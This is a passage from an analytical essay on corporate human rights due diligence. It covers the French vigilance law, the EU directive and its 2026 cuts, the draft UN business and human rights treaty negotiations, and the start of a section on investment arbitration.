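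The bill also would have fined companies that had no plan. According to Foley Hoag's *The French Duty of Vigilance Law*, the Constitutional Council struck down those fines on 23 March 2017, and the rest of the law took effect five days later. The Council thought Parliament had defined the duty too loosely to punish anyone for breaching it, and the Norms had the same problem.

The French law left enforcement to private lawsuits. *ESG Ratings and the French Duty of Vigilance Law* (2026) explains that anyone harmed by a company's failure to comply can sue it for damages. Claimants must still prove that better vigilance would have prevented the harm, which is difficult when the evidence is in the company's files and the accident happened at a supplier abroad. People with a legitimate interest can also ask a judge to order a company to comply. In December 2023, in the first ruling on the merits,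 a Paris court ordered the postal company La Poste to improve its written plan, but nobody received compensation.

An official French assessment, summarised in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *French High Council for the Economy publishes first assessment*, found the law useful because it gave "force of law" to principles drawn from soft law. But it also called for a state service to promote the law's application.

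### The EU directive and the cuts of 2025 and 2026

The European Union went further on enforcement. *Directive (EU) 2024/1760* (2024) requires member states to impose due diligence on large companies, so it binds those companies indirectly. Each state must appoint an independent authority that can investigate companies, order them to stop a breach and fine them. Anyone with objective reasons to suspect a breach can submit concerns, and the authority must assess them and explain its decision. Victims could also sue under a common EU rule on liability.

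The directive is narrower than the Guiding Principles in how it treats customers. Its "chain of activities" covers a company's suppliers, but on the customer side it covers only businesses that distribute, transport or store a product on the company's behalf. It leaves out harm that customers do with the product. If a police force used a company's surveillance equipment to find and torture dissidents, the abuse could be directly linked to the company under Ruggie's text but would fall outside the directive's chain of activities. The same would be true of many misuses of AI models.

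Lawmakers had begun to narrow the directive before adopting it. *EU Directive on Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence (CSDDD)* (2024) recounts that in 2021 the European Parliament wanted to cover all large companies and even some small ones in risky industries. The European Commission's 2022 proposal set the threshold at 500 employees and €150 million in turnover, but also covered some other large companies. The final threshold was 1,000 employees and €450 million.

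The Commission proposed new cuts on 26 February 2025, less than a year after the directive had passed, according to Clifford Chance's *Omnibus I* (2026). It presented them as simplification. A report on European competitiveness had called the due diligence rules "a major source of regulatory burden". The EU was also under American pressure, and in a joint statement with the United States in August 2025, quoted by the Japanese stock exchange group JPX (2025), it undertook to propose changes to the liability and climate rules. Parliament and the member states' governments agreed on the cuts that December. They took effect on 18 March 2026, according to CSR in Deutschland's *Omnibus 1 Directive comes into force*.

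| | Adopted in 2024 | After the 2026 cuts |
|---|---|---|
| EU companies covered | Over 1,000 employees and €450 million worldwide turnover | Over 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion |
| Foreign companies covered | Over €450 million turnover in the EU | Over €1.5 billion |
| Upper limit on fines | At least 5% of worldwide turnover | 3% |
| Liability to victims | Common EU rule | Left to national law |
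| Climate transition plan | Required | Repealed |
| Start date | In stages, 2027 to 2029 | July 2029 |

The amended European Union directive lowered the largest possible fine for a company with a turnover of €2 billion from at least €100 million to €60 million. The change to liability matters more to victims. Each member state now decides whether a due diligence failure makes a company liable, though victims are still entitled to full compensation if a national court holds the company liable. A worker injured at a supplier's factory might therefore have a claim against a French buyer but none against a buyer based in another member state.

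The amendments also bar states from adopting general due diligence duties that differ from the directive's core steps, although states may regulate specific products, services or situations more strictly. France may now narrow its 2017 law to match the directive.

The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which campaigns for corporate accountability, called the cuts a "massive rollback" but regards the directive as a "landmark shift". Both descriptions seem fair. Very large companies will have to carry out due diligence under official supervision, which the Guiding Principles alone could not require. But no company has to comply before July 2029, eighteen years after the Human Rights Council endorsed the principles, and lawmakers could cut the directive again before then.

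### What companies have done

The World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit organisation, scores large companies on their human rights policies and practices, based mainly on what they publish. Its 2022 Corporate Human Rights Benchmark covered 127 companies in food and agriculture, information technology and car manufacturing. Performance had improved over five years, but 36 per cent of the companies scored zero on due diligence, according to the Alliance's *New research shows the urgent need for legislation to accelerate business action* (2022). The Alliance also found that 75 per cent of the companies that had improved most had a senior-level process for dealing with human rights.

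The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Corporate Human Rights Benchmark 2023 Insights Report* (2023) found that most companies left the people whose rights were at stake out of the assessment process.

In 2024, thirteen years after the endorsement, a broader benchmark covered 2,000 of the world's most influential companies. Evidensia's *90% of world's 2000 most influential companies do not meet societal expectations* reports that 80 per cent of them scored zero on identifying, assessing and acting on risks, the first steps of due diligence. The 2022 benchmark covered different companies, so the two results don't show whether performance changed. Some companies may also do more than they publish.

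The World Benchmarking Alliance reports that companies based in countries with human rights legislation scored nearly 60 per cent higher on due diligence. This supports the case for binding law only moderately, because countries that pass such laws may also have stronger unions and more demanding investors. A law that requires companies to publish a plan will also raise a score based on what companies publish, even if workers are no safer.

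The evidence on cost is better. Bernhard Reinsberg and Christoph Steinert used data on more than 11,000 French firms to compare companies just above the vigilance law's size threshold with those just below it. Firms of nearly the same size should be alike in most other ways, so a gap between the two groups would probably be due to the law. UZH News' *Ethical Supply Chains* reports that Reinsberg and Steinert found no evidence that the law had reduced profit or revenue. The University of Glasgow's *The French Duty of Vigilance Law* reports some higher costs at first, but no significant long-term disadvantage. The comparison provides little evidence about the very largest groups, which are far above the threshold. The result weakens the argument that due diligence laws ruin competitiveness, but a law can also cost companies little because they change very little in response.

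### Procedure without remedy

Critics of the Guiding Principles make two related complaints. The first is that the principles leave victims without a remedy. The fishing crews in the shrimp example have no claim against the supermarket under Ruggie's text, and their own government may be unable or unwilling to help them. Where a company should provide a remedy, only national law can force it to. Ruggie himself listed the obstacles in national courts, including the cost of lawsuits, a shortage of lawyers willing to take them and rules that let corporate groups avoid responsibility. But he asked states only to consider ways of reducing these obstacles.

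The other complaint is that companies can replace action with procedure. A company may publish a policy, hire auditors and issue reports while conditions in its suppliers' factories stay the same. The French business school EDHEC argues that laws requiring elaborate management procedures generally fail unless the company's culture supports them. Ruggie had tried to prevent this by requiring companies to consult the people affected and track results. These appear to be among the steps companies skip most often. In the 2024 benchmark, only 9 per cent of companies gave examples of how they engaged with affected people.

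Ruggie answered critics with what he called "principled pragmatism". He defined it in 2006 as an unflinching commitment to strengthening human rights and an attachment to "what works best in creating change where it matters most", in people's daily lives. Amnesty International told him that this approach worried it because, as Lifeworth's review of that year explains, Amnesty holds that rights should never be relative to circumstance. Ruggie argued that no single measure would solve the problem, and that a standard everyone accepted could produce steady progress, while a binding text that governments rejected would help nobody.

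Judged by Ruggie's own test of practical results, the record is mixed. The Guiding Principles gave legislators a ready-made concept of due diligence, and the French and EU laws are more than the Norms produced. But there is little evidence so far that workers and communities are better off, and when the EU cut back its directive, it kept most of the procedure and dropped the common right to sue. Ruggie wrote in 2011 that endorsement of the Principles would mark only "the end of the beginning" and would not rule out other long-term developments. Three years later, a divided Human Rights Council voted to start work on a treaty.

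## What the draft UN treaty on business and human rights would require

The draft UN treaty would require governments to pass laws that stop companies from abusing human rights and that let victims sue. Its operative articles place no duties directly on companies, although the first paper on the treaty's contents, in 2017, included such duties.

The open-ended intergovernmental working group (OEIGWG), a UN body open to all member states and chaired by Ecuador, is negotiating the treaty. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre lists five drafts between 2018 and 2023. In 2025 governments were still negotiating from the last one, OEIGWG's *Updated draft legally binding instrument* (July 2023).

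### How companies' duties left the text

OEIGWG's *Elements for the Draft Legally Binding Instrument* (2017) listed separate obligations for states, companies and international organisations. Companies were to obey applicable law, respect human rights throughout their supply chains, prevent harm, and provide redress when a court or other legitimate body had ordered it. The "zero draft" of 2018 and every later draft have omitted the company obligations and required states to legislate instead.

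| | 2017 paper: companies "shall" | July 2023 draft: states "shall adopt" measures to |
|---|---|---|
| Respect | "respect internationally recognized human rights, wherever they operate" | "ensure respect by business enterprises for internationally recognized human rights" |
| Prevention | "prevent human rights impacts of their activities" | "prevent the involvement of business enterprises in human rights abuse" |
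| Procedures | "design, adopt and implement internal policies" | "ensure the practice of human rights due diligence" |

Companies would have to behave in much the same way under either text, but the 2017 wording would have bound them directly, while the 2023 wording would bind them only indirectly.

The 2017 paper was less radical than this comparison suggests. It left nearly all enforcement to states and only invited those without corporate criminal liability to introduce it. Its wording was also inconsistent, since its list of principles mentioned only a "responsibility" of companies to respect human rights.

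Business federations still rejected it. Their joint statement, ICC's *UN treaty on business and human rights* (2017), called the paper "a big step backwards" that endangered the consensus behind the Guiding Principles. The zero draft appeared nine months later without the list, though it is hard to establish how far this opposition caused the change.

### Transnational companies or all companies

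Resolution 26/9, which started the negotiations in 2014, had a footnote that excluded local businesses registered under national law. Many developing countries want the treaty to keep that exclusion. They argue that national law already governs domestic companies, while transnational groups can escape it by moving assets and liability across borders. *The UN Treaty on Business and Human Rights* (Uribe Terán, 2026) traces this argument through the drafts. Industrialised countries reply that a treaty for transnational companies alone would treat businesses unequally and put foreign investors at a disadvantage.

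A worker who loses an arm in a factory needs compensation whether the factory is locally or foreign owned, which favours the wider scope. But local courts can usually reach the owner and assets of a locally owned factory, so the treaty would add less in those cases.

The drafts moved towards the industrialised countries' position. Article 3 of the zero draft covered business activities "of a transnational character". The 2019 draft extended this to all business activities, "including particularly but not limited to" transnational ones (Backer 2019, *Textual Analysis of Article 3 in the Shadow of the Zero Draft*). The 2020 draft (reproduced in Backer 2020) let states adjust how companies meet their obligations according to the companies' size, their sector and the severity of the harm. The 2021 and 2023 drafts kept the broad scope while emphasising transnational activities.

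That emphasis has little legal effect. If the treaty covers every company, a state that leaves its local companies unregulated is in breach, however much the text stresses transnational ones. Some states still support the narrow scope. OEIGWG's *Updated draft legally binding instrument* (2024), a version with governments' amendments, shows nine states, including China, Colombia and South Africa, backing a change from "business enterprises" to "transnational corporations" in one paragraph of the preamble. France's national human rights commission, CNCDH (2023), wants to keep the broad scope. It welcomed some of the July 2023 changes but also found "major setbacks" in them.

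### What the July 2023 draft asks of states

Article 1 defines a human rights abuse as an act or omission connected with business activities that harms someone's ability to enjoy a recognised right. This covers both poisoning a well and dismissing a union organiser. Britain proposed limiting the definition to acts that would violate human rights if a state had committed them.

Articles 4 and 5 require states to guarantee victims access to justice and to reparation, such as compensation, rehabilitation or the clean-up of polluted land. Victims can bring claims through a representative or, in appropriate cases, a class action. The articles also require states to protect victims and their witnesses from reprisals, investigate abuses promptly and impartially, and order urgent protective measures while a case is pending.

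Article 6, on prevention, would require a state to regulate all businesses within its territory or jurisdiction, or otherwise under its control, and to create "legally enforceable requirements" for human rights due diligence. Article 7, on remedy, is less demanding because it would require states only to "progressively reduce" the obstacles that keep victims out of court, with no deadline.

Under Article 8, each state must set up a "comprehensive and adequate" system of liability. Liability can be criminal, civil or administrative, subject to the state's legal principles, so a country that does not recognise corporate crime could rely on damages and fines. The system must cover conspiring in an abuse and "aiding, abetting, facilitating, and counselling" one. Penalties must be effective, proportionate and dissuasive.

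Under Article 9, a state's courts must be able to hear a case if the abuse or the harm occurred in that state, if a company domiciled there or a person who is a national or resident carried out the abuse, or if a victim bringing a civil claim is a national or resident. A company is domiciled wherever it is registered or has its central management or its main assets, operations or business. Article 10 abolishes time limits for the gravest crimes, such as genocide, and requires reasonable ones for everything else. Article 11 lets a victim ask the court to apply the law of the place where the harmful conduct or its effects occurred, or of the defendant's domicile.

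Article 12 provides for legal assistance and judicial cooperation between states, which matters because the documents, witnesses and assets in these cases are often in different countries. The 2017 paper gave examples of such cooperation, including taking evidence, running joint investigations and freezing assets. It also proposed that each state enforce final judgments from the others, except those obtained by fraud or without giving the defendant a fair chance to respond.

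Article 15 creates a committee of experts to review states' reports and issue recommendations. The committee in the 2017 paper would have had eighteen members and the power to "assess, investigate and monitor the conduct and operations" of transnational corporations. The duties have since moved from companies to states, so the committee would now supervise states instead.

The Global Campaign's *Analysis of the Updated Draft Legally Binding Instrument* (2024), by a coalition of 260 unions, social movements and other groups, objects most to Articles 6 to 9. It complains that their wording came almost entirely from suggestions the Chair had circulated in 2022 rather than from the text states had been negotiating, OEIGWG's *Legally Binding Instrument* (2021). According to the coalition, the 2021 text had made parent companies liable for abuses by entities under some form of their control, and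 the 2023 text removed this, along with several paragraphs on criminal liability. The coalition calls the new articles "toothless", which is too strong for Article 6, since it would make due diligence compulsory in every state that joined. The description is fairer for Article 8, because parent companies rarely conspire with their subsidiaries to injure people and more often fail to stop a danger.

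### The Chair's suggested changes of 2025

In October 2025 the Chair circulated thirteen redrafts of provisions in Articles 4 to 11. *Linda Wood Reporting From the Eleventh session of the open-ended intergovernmental working* (Backer, 2025) reproduces them with the Chair's explanations. The redrafts have no legal status and do not replace the 2023 text. Governments made only general comments on them that month and asked for more time.

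The most important changes concern liability. Article 8.3 would require states to make companies liable for causing or contributing to an abuse, including by omission, and would drop the criminal-law terms conspiring and aiding. A new Article 8.6 *bis* would add joint and several liability for "failure to take adequate measures to prevent foreseeable human rights abuses" by a business partner, which means the victim could collect the full amount from either company. According to the Chair's notes, this would cover subsidiaries, contractors and suppliers, and a parent company could avoid liability by showing it had taken adequate precautions. The suggested article itself does not specify who has the burden of proof on this point.

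Another new provision, a "forum of necessity", would let a court hear a civil claim outside its normal jurisdiction if no other court was available and the case had a sufficient connection with the country, such as the victim's residence or the company's assets there. The Chair also proposes that states regulate their companies' activities "domestically or abroad" and include environmental protection in due diligence.

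Some of the changes would give states more freedom. One would replace "shall" with "may" in the provision that liability be criminal, civil or administrative. Another would make a victim's request to apply another country's law subject to the legal principles of the state hearing the case. The Chair would also drop the location of a company's main assets or operations as a ground of domicile, partly because the location of assets may have nothing to do with the dispute.

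The International Federation for Human Rights (FIDH) supports most of the redrafts but found weaknesses in them. In its *Analysis of the Chair-Rapporteur's proposed reformulations of selected provisions* (2026), FIDH warns that a phrase added to Article 8.1, which ties liability to a company's "own actions or omissions", could be read as excluding liability for contributing to someone else's abuse. That reading would contradict the new Article 8.3. FIDH also wants companies to be liable for failing to carry out due diligence even when no one has yet been harmed, and wants a court to be able to hear a case as a forum of necessity whenever no other court can guarantee a fair trial.

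The Chair's redraft of Article 6.2 refers to rights found in a state's treaties, customary law, general principles and national law. FIDH is also right to fear that this would leave out rights that appear only in UN declarations and resolutions, such as those on Indigenous peoples and a healthy environment, unless those rights had become binding in some other way.

### A burst tank at a foreign subsidiary

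Suppose a chemicals company has a wholly owned subsidiary in another country. The subsidiary's manager warns the parent company that an acid tank is corroded and asks for money to replace it. The parent refuses, the tank bursts, and a woman living next door is badly burned. Both countries have joined the treaty and passed the laws it requires.

She complains to the authorities in the host state, where she lives. The state must investigate and protect her from reprisals. If a second tank is leaking, she can ask for an urgent order to empty it while the case is pending.

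Next she needs a court. Host-state courts can hear claims against both companies, because the injury happened there. But the subsidiary has little money, so she would rather sue the parent in its home state. Article 9 gives courts there jurisdiction if a company domiciled there "carried out" the abuse. The parent will argue that it carried out nothing and merely declined to spend money. She can answer that Article 1 defines an abuse to include omissions, though the Chair admits in the notes that the present wording might not cover them. The home state's ordinary rules may give its courts jurisdiction anyway, since courts commonly accept claims against companies based in their own country.

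She may not be able to sue the subsidiary in the same home-state case. In the notes, the Chair favours restoring an earlier rule that let victims sue closely connected companies together, but the suggested text of Article 9 does not contain it. The home-state court might also decline the case because it considers the host state a more suitable place for the trial. Article 9.3 requires the court to respect victims' rights when it does so, which is weaker than the 2021 draft's ban on declining cases for this reason.

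If the case goes ahead, she can ask the judge to apply whichever country's law suits her better. The Chair concedes in the notes that the 2023 wording doesn't make clear whether the judge has to agree. To prove her claim, she needs the manager's warning and the parent's reply. Article 7 would help her request such documents from the companies, and the court could get the host state's inspection reports through the cooperation Article 12 provides for.

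Liability is the hardest step. Under the July 2023 text, refusing to pay for a tank is hardly "aiding" or "counselling" an abuse, so she would have to rely on the home state's general system of liability under Article 8.1. The result would depend on how that state had designed its system. The Chair's Article 8.6 *bis* would make her case much stronger, because the danger was foreseeable and the parent did nothing about it. She could then collect all her damages from the parent.

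A judgment from the home state would be fairly easy to enforce because the parent's assets are there. If she had won against the parent in the host state, the home state would have to recognise the judgment before she could enforce it against those assets. The Chair's notes suggest that stronger rules on recognising judgments would address hidden assets better than a wide ground of jurisdiction would.

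Suppose the home state has ratified the treaty but passed no law to carry it out. The committee could criticise the government, but the parent company would have broken no duty under the treaty. She could use only whatever remedies national law already offered.

### Restoring direct duties

That gap is the best argument for putting companies' duties back. Several governments have proposed doing so in the preamble, which currently gives companies a "responsibility" to respect human rights. John Ruggie chose that word for the Guiding Principles because it implied no legal duty. Cuba, Egypt, Bolivia, South Africa, Malawi and Colombia asked to change it to "obligation", while Panama and Peru wanted to keep "responsibility". Cameroon, Colombia and Ghana proposed adding a paragraph that would come very close to creating a direct corporate duty, since under it companies' obligations come from international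 human rights law and "exist independently" of the law of home and host states.

The Global Campaign objects to the draft's use of "violation" for acts by states and "abuse" for acts by companies, because the distinction implies that companies have no international obligations to violate. It argues that they do, citing the 1970 *Barcelona Traction* judgment, in which the International Court of Justice treated basic human rights as a concern of all states. But the Court was discussing obligations that states owe to the international community, so the judgment is poor evidence that companies already have any. The campaign doesn't need this argument, since states can create new duties for companies by treaty.

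Changing only the preamble would achieve little. A preamble helps judges interpret a treaty but does not normally create duties, so a company could still point out that every operative article is addressed to states. To bind companies, the treaty would need an article that imposes duties on them, and rules on whose acts count as a company's and what the company owes after a breach.

Restoring the 2017 list would also bring back its requirement that companies "use their influence" to promote human rights, which is open to the objections Ruggie made to "spheres of influence" in the UN Norms. Those objections are much weaker against a short list of prohibitions, such as those on forced labour and complicity in torture, which a company can obey without taking over any function of government. But a short list would not cover the burst tank, and most injuries to workers and neighbours are of that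 kind.

The political objection applies to any list of direct duties. Business federations opposed such duties in 2017, and a treaty that the main home states refuse to join will not help the people their companies injure. Supporters can reply that dropping the duties did not persuade those states to back the treaty either.

### An international tribunal

Even a clear duty needs a court to apply it. The 2017 paper suggested an "International Court on Transnational Corporations and Human Rights", or special chambers in existing international or regional courts. The idea came up again at the working group's twelfth session in October 2026. *Un tribunal pour les multinationales* (Huruy, 2026), an article in the Geneva newspaper *Le Courrier*, reported that a tribunal to rule on transnational companies' responsibility for human rights violations had become part of the negotiations and was gaining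 support.

A tribunal would be most useful where the host state's courts are weak or corrupt and the home state's courts refuse the case. It could hear claims against a parent company and its subsidiary together, which would have spared the burned woman much of her difficulty over jurisdiction. It could also develop one set of rules on parent companies' liability, while the current draft would leave each country to write its own.

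A court would still need law to apply. Without direct duties in the treaty, the judges would have to decide claims under national law, as an arbitrator does, or find duties for companies in customary international law, which contains few. The proposals for a court and for direct duties therefore belong together, but each makes the other harder for governments to accept.

The histories of the International Criminal Court and the Malabo Protocol suggest that few governments would join such a tribunal. A single court could hear only a small fraction of the world's claims against companies, so it would have to select cases or wait until national courts had failed. It would also depend on states to collect what a company owed, as the Lebanon tribunal did. Special chambers in existing courts would cost less, but those courts' member states would first have to agree to change the founding treaties.

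An optional protocol, a separate agreement that states can choose whether to join, would avoid some of this. The 2018 zero draft came with one. Governments that wanted a tribunal could set it up without driving others away from the main treaty. But the home states of the largest companies would probably stay out, and the tribunal would then have to rule on companies whose assets and records were mostly in countries with no obligation to cooperate.

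## How the UN treaty has been negotiated since 2014

The home states of most of the world's largest companies opposed the treaty before anyone had drafted it. On 26 June 2014 the UN Human Rights Council adopted resolution 26/9, which Ecuador and South Africa had proposed, by 20 votes to 14, with 13 abstentions. The resolution set up a working group to write a binding instrument on transnational corporations and other businesses. The group has since held twelve sessions, and governments are waiting for another draft.

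The working group is open to all UN member states, including those not on the Council. It meets in Geneva for five days a year, usually in October. Ecuador has chaired it since the first session in July 2015. Governments propose changes, business associations and campaign groups comment, and the Chair decides what goes into the next draft. The Council and the General Assembly could approve a finished text by vote, but it would bind only the states that ratified it.

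### The vote of 2014

| Regional group | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 7 | 2 | 4 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Eastern Europe | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Western Europe and others | 0 | 7 | 0 |

The United States, Japan, South Korea and every EU member then on the Council, including Germany, France, Britain and Italy, voted against the resolution. But China, India and Russia, which also have large companies, voted for it. Ecuador had no vote because it was not on the Council that year. Among the Latin American members, only Cuba and Venezuela supported the resolution, while Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Costa Rica, Mexico and Peru abstained.

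The opponents mainly argued that a treaty would divide governments that had only recently united behind the Guiding Principles. Many also disliked the footnote that excluded local businesses. The next day the Council adopted, without a vote, a resolution led by Norway that continued work on the Guiding Principles.

### How governments have moved

After the vote, the United States said it would not join the working group and urged others to stay away too. It first attended in October 2021, under President Biden. It still opposed the draft but offered to discuss a looser framework agreement. In February 2025, President Trump ordered American officials to stop taking part in the Human Rights Council, the working group's parent body.

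In 2015, the EU left the first session early after other governments refused to extend the talks to all companies, but it returned the following year. The drafts since 2019 have had the wider scope it wanted, yet for years it had no mandate from its member states to negotiate. Among those states, France and Portugal joined the "Friends of the Chair", a small group of governments that seeks compromises between regions. Austria, which voted against the resolution, has never spoken in the talks, according to Südwind's *UN-Verhandlungen zu Wirtschaft und Menschenrechten* (2026), an appeal by two Austrian campaign groups. CIDSE, an alliance of Catholic development agencies, still described the EU's engagement as "crucial" in October 2026.

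Britain now takes a detailed part in the negotiations and has proposed amendments, but that does not mean it supports a treaty. In its October 2025 *UK Statement for the Open-Ended Intergovernmental Working Group on Transnational Corporations*, the UK Government thanked Ecuador for its leadership and said it remained committed to implementing the Guiding Principles.

China and Russia have been less helpful to the treaty than their votes in 2014 suggested. China wants to limit it to transnational corporations and has resisted giving foreign courts broad jurisdiction. Chinese companies have invested heavily abroad since 2014, which gives China more reason to worry about suits in those courts. According to ESCR-Net (2026), a network of human rights groups, a representative of FIAN International said in May 2026 that "defensive contributions" from Russia, Saudi Arabia, Japan and Britain had not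 helped. FIAN, which campaigns for the right to food, advocates a strong treaty, but its criticism groups Russia with Japan and Britain, which both voted against starting the talks.

African governments have supported the treaty more steadily than those of any other region. Latin American governments have moved most clearly towards it. Brazil and Mexico abstained in 2014, but at the May 2026 consultation an observer from Franciscans International, a Catholic human rights organisation, listed both among the defenders of stronger protections, along with Colombia, Uruguay and Palestine.

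Governments also disagree over matters that have little to do with corporate liability. An earlier ESCR-Net report (2026) says that some Gulf countries coordinated their opposition to protections concerning gender and sexual diversity in October 2025. Other governments have resisted any reference to the right to a healthy environment, although the General Assembly has recognised that right.

### What business and campaign groups want

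Business federations, led by the International Organisation of Employers and the International Chamber of Commerce, still defend the consensus behind the Guiding Principles and would rather governments implement the principles than sign a treaty. In October 2025, business representatives called on the working group to rewrite or delete central provisions of the draft and argued that its rules on jurisdiction would undermine international law.

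Alreem Kamal, who spoke for ESCR-Net and the Syrian Legal Development Programme, replied that Article 9 relies on "clear, accepted links" between a case and a court. Two of the links fit that description, since courts commonly hear claims against defendants based in their country or over injuries that happened there. A third, the victim's nationality or residence, is less accepted. French law has long let French citizens sue foreigners in France solely because they are French, but EU law forbids them to use that privilege against defendants based in the EU. The business objection therefore has some merit for the third link, but it does not justify removing the other two.

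Campaign groups argue that voluntary standards have failed and that companies exploit gaps in national laws. *MAB participa de jornada internacional em Genebra pelo avanço do Tratado* (Carla, 2026), written for a Brazilian movement of people affected by dams, reports the complaint that some companies follow protective rules in rich countries and weaken the same rules in poorer ones. The movement belongs to the Global Campaign, a coalition that wants a treaty that binds companies as well as states, focuses on transnational corporations and creates an international tribunal. According to *¡Jaque mate! La larga marcha contra la impunidad de las transnacionales* (Rusca, 2026), the coalition also objects that trade and investment agreements already protect companies' interests internationally, while people injured by those companies must usually rely on national courts.

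The two camps disagree about who should take part in the negotiations. In Friends of the Earth International's *UN Binding Treaty negotiations kick off as Checkmate on corporate power nears*, one campaigner complains that corporate lobbyists are "sneaking in" as non-governmental organisations. But business federations enter under the same UN arrangements as the campaigners, and excluding them from the talks in Geneva would not stop them from lobbying ministers at home. Requiring lobbyists to disclose whom they represent and which governments they have met would probably achieve more than excluding them.

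### The sessions of 2025 and 2026

The eleventh session ran from 20 to 24 October 2025. Sixty-three states attended, about a third of the UN's membership, according to the UN report cited in CIDSE's *11th Session of the Open-Ended Intergovernmental Working Group on Transnational Corporations* (2025). They negotiated Articles 12 to 24 line by line and discussed the Chair's suggested redrafts of the earlier articles. The Chair, Marcelo Vázquez Bermúdez, announced that he intended to finish the treaty within two years, or by about October 2027.

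Three consultations followed in 2026. The last, on 28 and 29 May, dealt with the preamble and the definitions in Article 1. Franciscans International's *UN prepares to continue negotiations on new treaty for transnational corporations* gives the attendance as 35 states, while ESCR-Net gives it as "more than 35". Several campaign groups wanted the preamble to mention armed conflict and environmental harm. FIDH complained that the preamble focused too much on the good companies may do and too little on the abuses that had led governments to start the talks.

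The twelfth session took place from 12 to 16 October 2026. The working group had planned to meet a week later, and CIDSE's announcement gave the dates as 16 to 22 October, but campaigners' statements and press reports from Geneva agree on the earlier week. The session did not produce a treaty text, but governments unanimously approved the Chair's recommendations for a new draft, three more consultations and another round of negotiations in October 2027. Carla reports that governments had until 15 November 2026 to submit contributions and that the Chair expects to publish the draft in February 2027.

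Cuba and Palestine spoke in favour of a tribunal, and the Global Campaign says other delegations showed interest, but Rusca stresses that governments did not agree to create one.

This schedule makes the Chair's two-year aim look unrealistic. The October 2027 session would be the first full round on the new draft, and governments would have five days to settle the disputes over scope, liability and jurisdiction that earlier sessions left unresolved.

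### Why twelve years have produced no agreed text

Lack of negotiating time is only part of the explanation. The working group's twelve five-day sessions add up to twelve working weeks, while the Rome conference on the International Criminal Court finished its statute in about five weeks. The Rome delegates had already spent years in preparatory meetings, but they also had a deadline and met every day. The working group disperses for most of the year. Diplomats change posts, the Chair issues new wording, and delegations reopen points their predecessors had discussed.

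A larger problem is that when the Chair makes concessions to one group of governments, the treaty tends to lose the support of another. Extending the treaty to all companies met a central EU demand but displeased governments that had voted for a treaty on transnational corporations. Leaving more to national law might reassure states that worry about sovereignty, but it also weakens the provisions that campaigners value most. The Chair has made both kinds of concession, and the main Western home states still haven't committed to ratifying the treaty.

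Campaigners blame business lobbying for the deadlock. Stop Corporate Impunity's *Human rights violations by corporations and their complicity in genocide* quotes Palestine's representative as accusing some states from the Global North of promoting "counter agendas that advance corporate interests". Lobbying has probably strengthened Western governments' resistance, but it does not easily explain the whole deadlock. China has its own reasons for keeping foreign judges away from its companies, and the Gulf states' objections about gender have nothing to do with profits.

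The EU's recent cuts to its own rules have made its agreement to the treaty harder to obtain. In 2026 it limited its due diligence directive to very large companies and left liability to national law, while the draft treaty covers businesses of every size. To join, EU governments would have to accept by treaty some of what they had just removed from EU law. But a treaty could also impose similar costs on their companies' foreign competitors, which gives them a reason to reconsider.

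Delay also does the opponents little harm, because the present law continues while the talks go on. Supporters could try to end the talks by calling a vote. Resolution 26/9 passed with the support of fewer than half of the Council's members, and a similar coalition might approve a text over Western objections. So far the Chair has sought broad agreement instead. ESCR-Net and its allies warned in May 2026 that this search "cannot come at the expense of the substance". Their fear is reasonable, but a vote would not make governments that opposed the text ratify it.

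### A treaty without the main home states

Supporters could reasonably argue that a treaty would be worth having even without the United States, Japan and the EU. The states that joined would have to regulate companies on their own territory, investigate abuses and open their courts to victims. If many host states joined, a mining company would find it harder to play one government off against another. Some members would also be home states. Carla's movement cites the collapse of mining dams at Mariana and Brumadinho in Brazil. Vale, which was involved in both, is a Brazilian company, so the treaty would cover a large transnational corporation in its home state if Brazil ratified it.

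The benefit would be much smaller if the parent company's home state had not joined the treaty. If only the host state had joined, the woman burned by acid from a subsidiary's tank could sue the parent there and perhaps win, but the parent might have few assets in the country apart from the damaged plant. The parent's home state would have no treaty obligation to hand over the manager's warning, recognise the judgment or hear her claim.

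She might still succeed in the home state under its ordinary law. In November 2025 the High Court in London held the mining group BHP, Vale's partner at Mariana, liable for that disaster under Brazilian law. The claimants did not need a treaty, but they did need an English court with jurisdiction, which they had partly because one of BHP's two parent companies was British at the time of the collapse. Victims of a company based in a country whose courts are less open to such claims would not have this route, and a treaty would not provide it unless that country had joined.

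The UN convention on migrant workers is a discouraging precedent for a business treaty. The General Assembly adopted it in 1990 and it took effect in 2003, but no major Western destination country has joined. Migrants can cite it as a standard, and it gives them some protection in the states that ratified it, but many of those are countries that people leave to find work. A business treaty ratified mainly by host states could have the same weakness, though less severely, because much corporate abuse happens in host states and their courts can deal with some of it.

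China's decision would therefore matter a lot. If it joined along with Brazil, India and South Africa, the treaty would cover many large companies at home and abroad, even without any Western members. But China would probably want weak rules on jurisdiction in return, as would Germany or Japan. A modest treaty that these countries ratified could do more for the burned woman than a strict one they ignored, provided it still let her sue the parent company in its home country and held the parent liable for dangers it could have prevented. Those provisions are among the ones governments disagree about most.

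## Duties of foreign investors in investment treaties and arbitration

Campaigners want an international tribunal that can hear claims against companies. Foreign investors can already take governments to international arbitration under more than two thousand investment treaties, and governments occasionally respond with counterclaims for money. Ecuador has won two, worth about $96 million in total. Argentina lost one over water supplies, but the arbitrators said in their reasoning that companies can owe duties under international law.

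### How an investor sues a state

In a bilateral investment treaty, two states promise to protect each other's investors. Each state typically promises to pay compensation if it expropriates (takes over) an investment, and to give investors "fair and equitable treatment", a loose standard that covers arbitrary conduct and broken assurances. An investor that thinks the host state has broken a promise can start arbitration itself, whereas at the International Court of Justice its home government would have to take up the complaint.

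Many of these cases go to the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), a World Bank body created by a 1965 convention. Three arbitrators usually hear a case. Each side appoints one, and ICSID can appoint the third, who presides, if the sides cannot agree.

Most of the treaties impose no duties on investors in return. Defenders usually argue that a host state does not need treaty duties because it can pass laws, levy fines and sue in its own courts, while an investor has no such power over the state. This argument is good while the company has assets in the country, but weaker after it leaves. Critics also argue that the threat of arbitration discourages governments from regulating. Uribe Terán sees this "regulatory chill" in climate policy, and reports that states negotiating the draft UN treaty still disagree about whether human rights should take precedence over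 investment agreements.

### What a counterclaim needs

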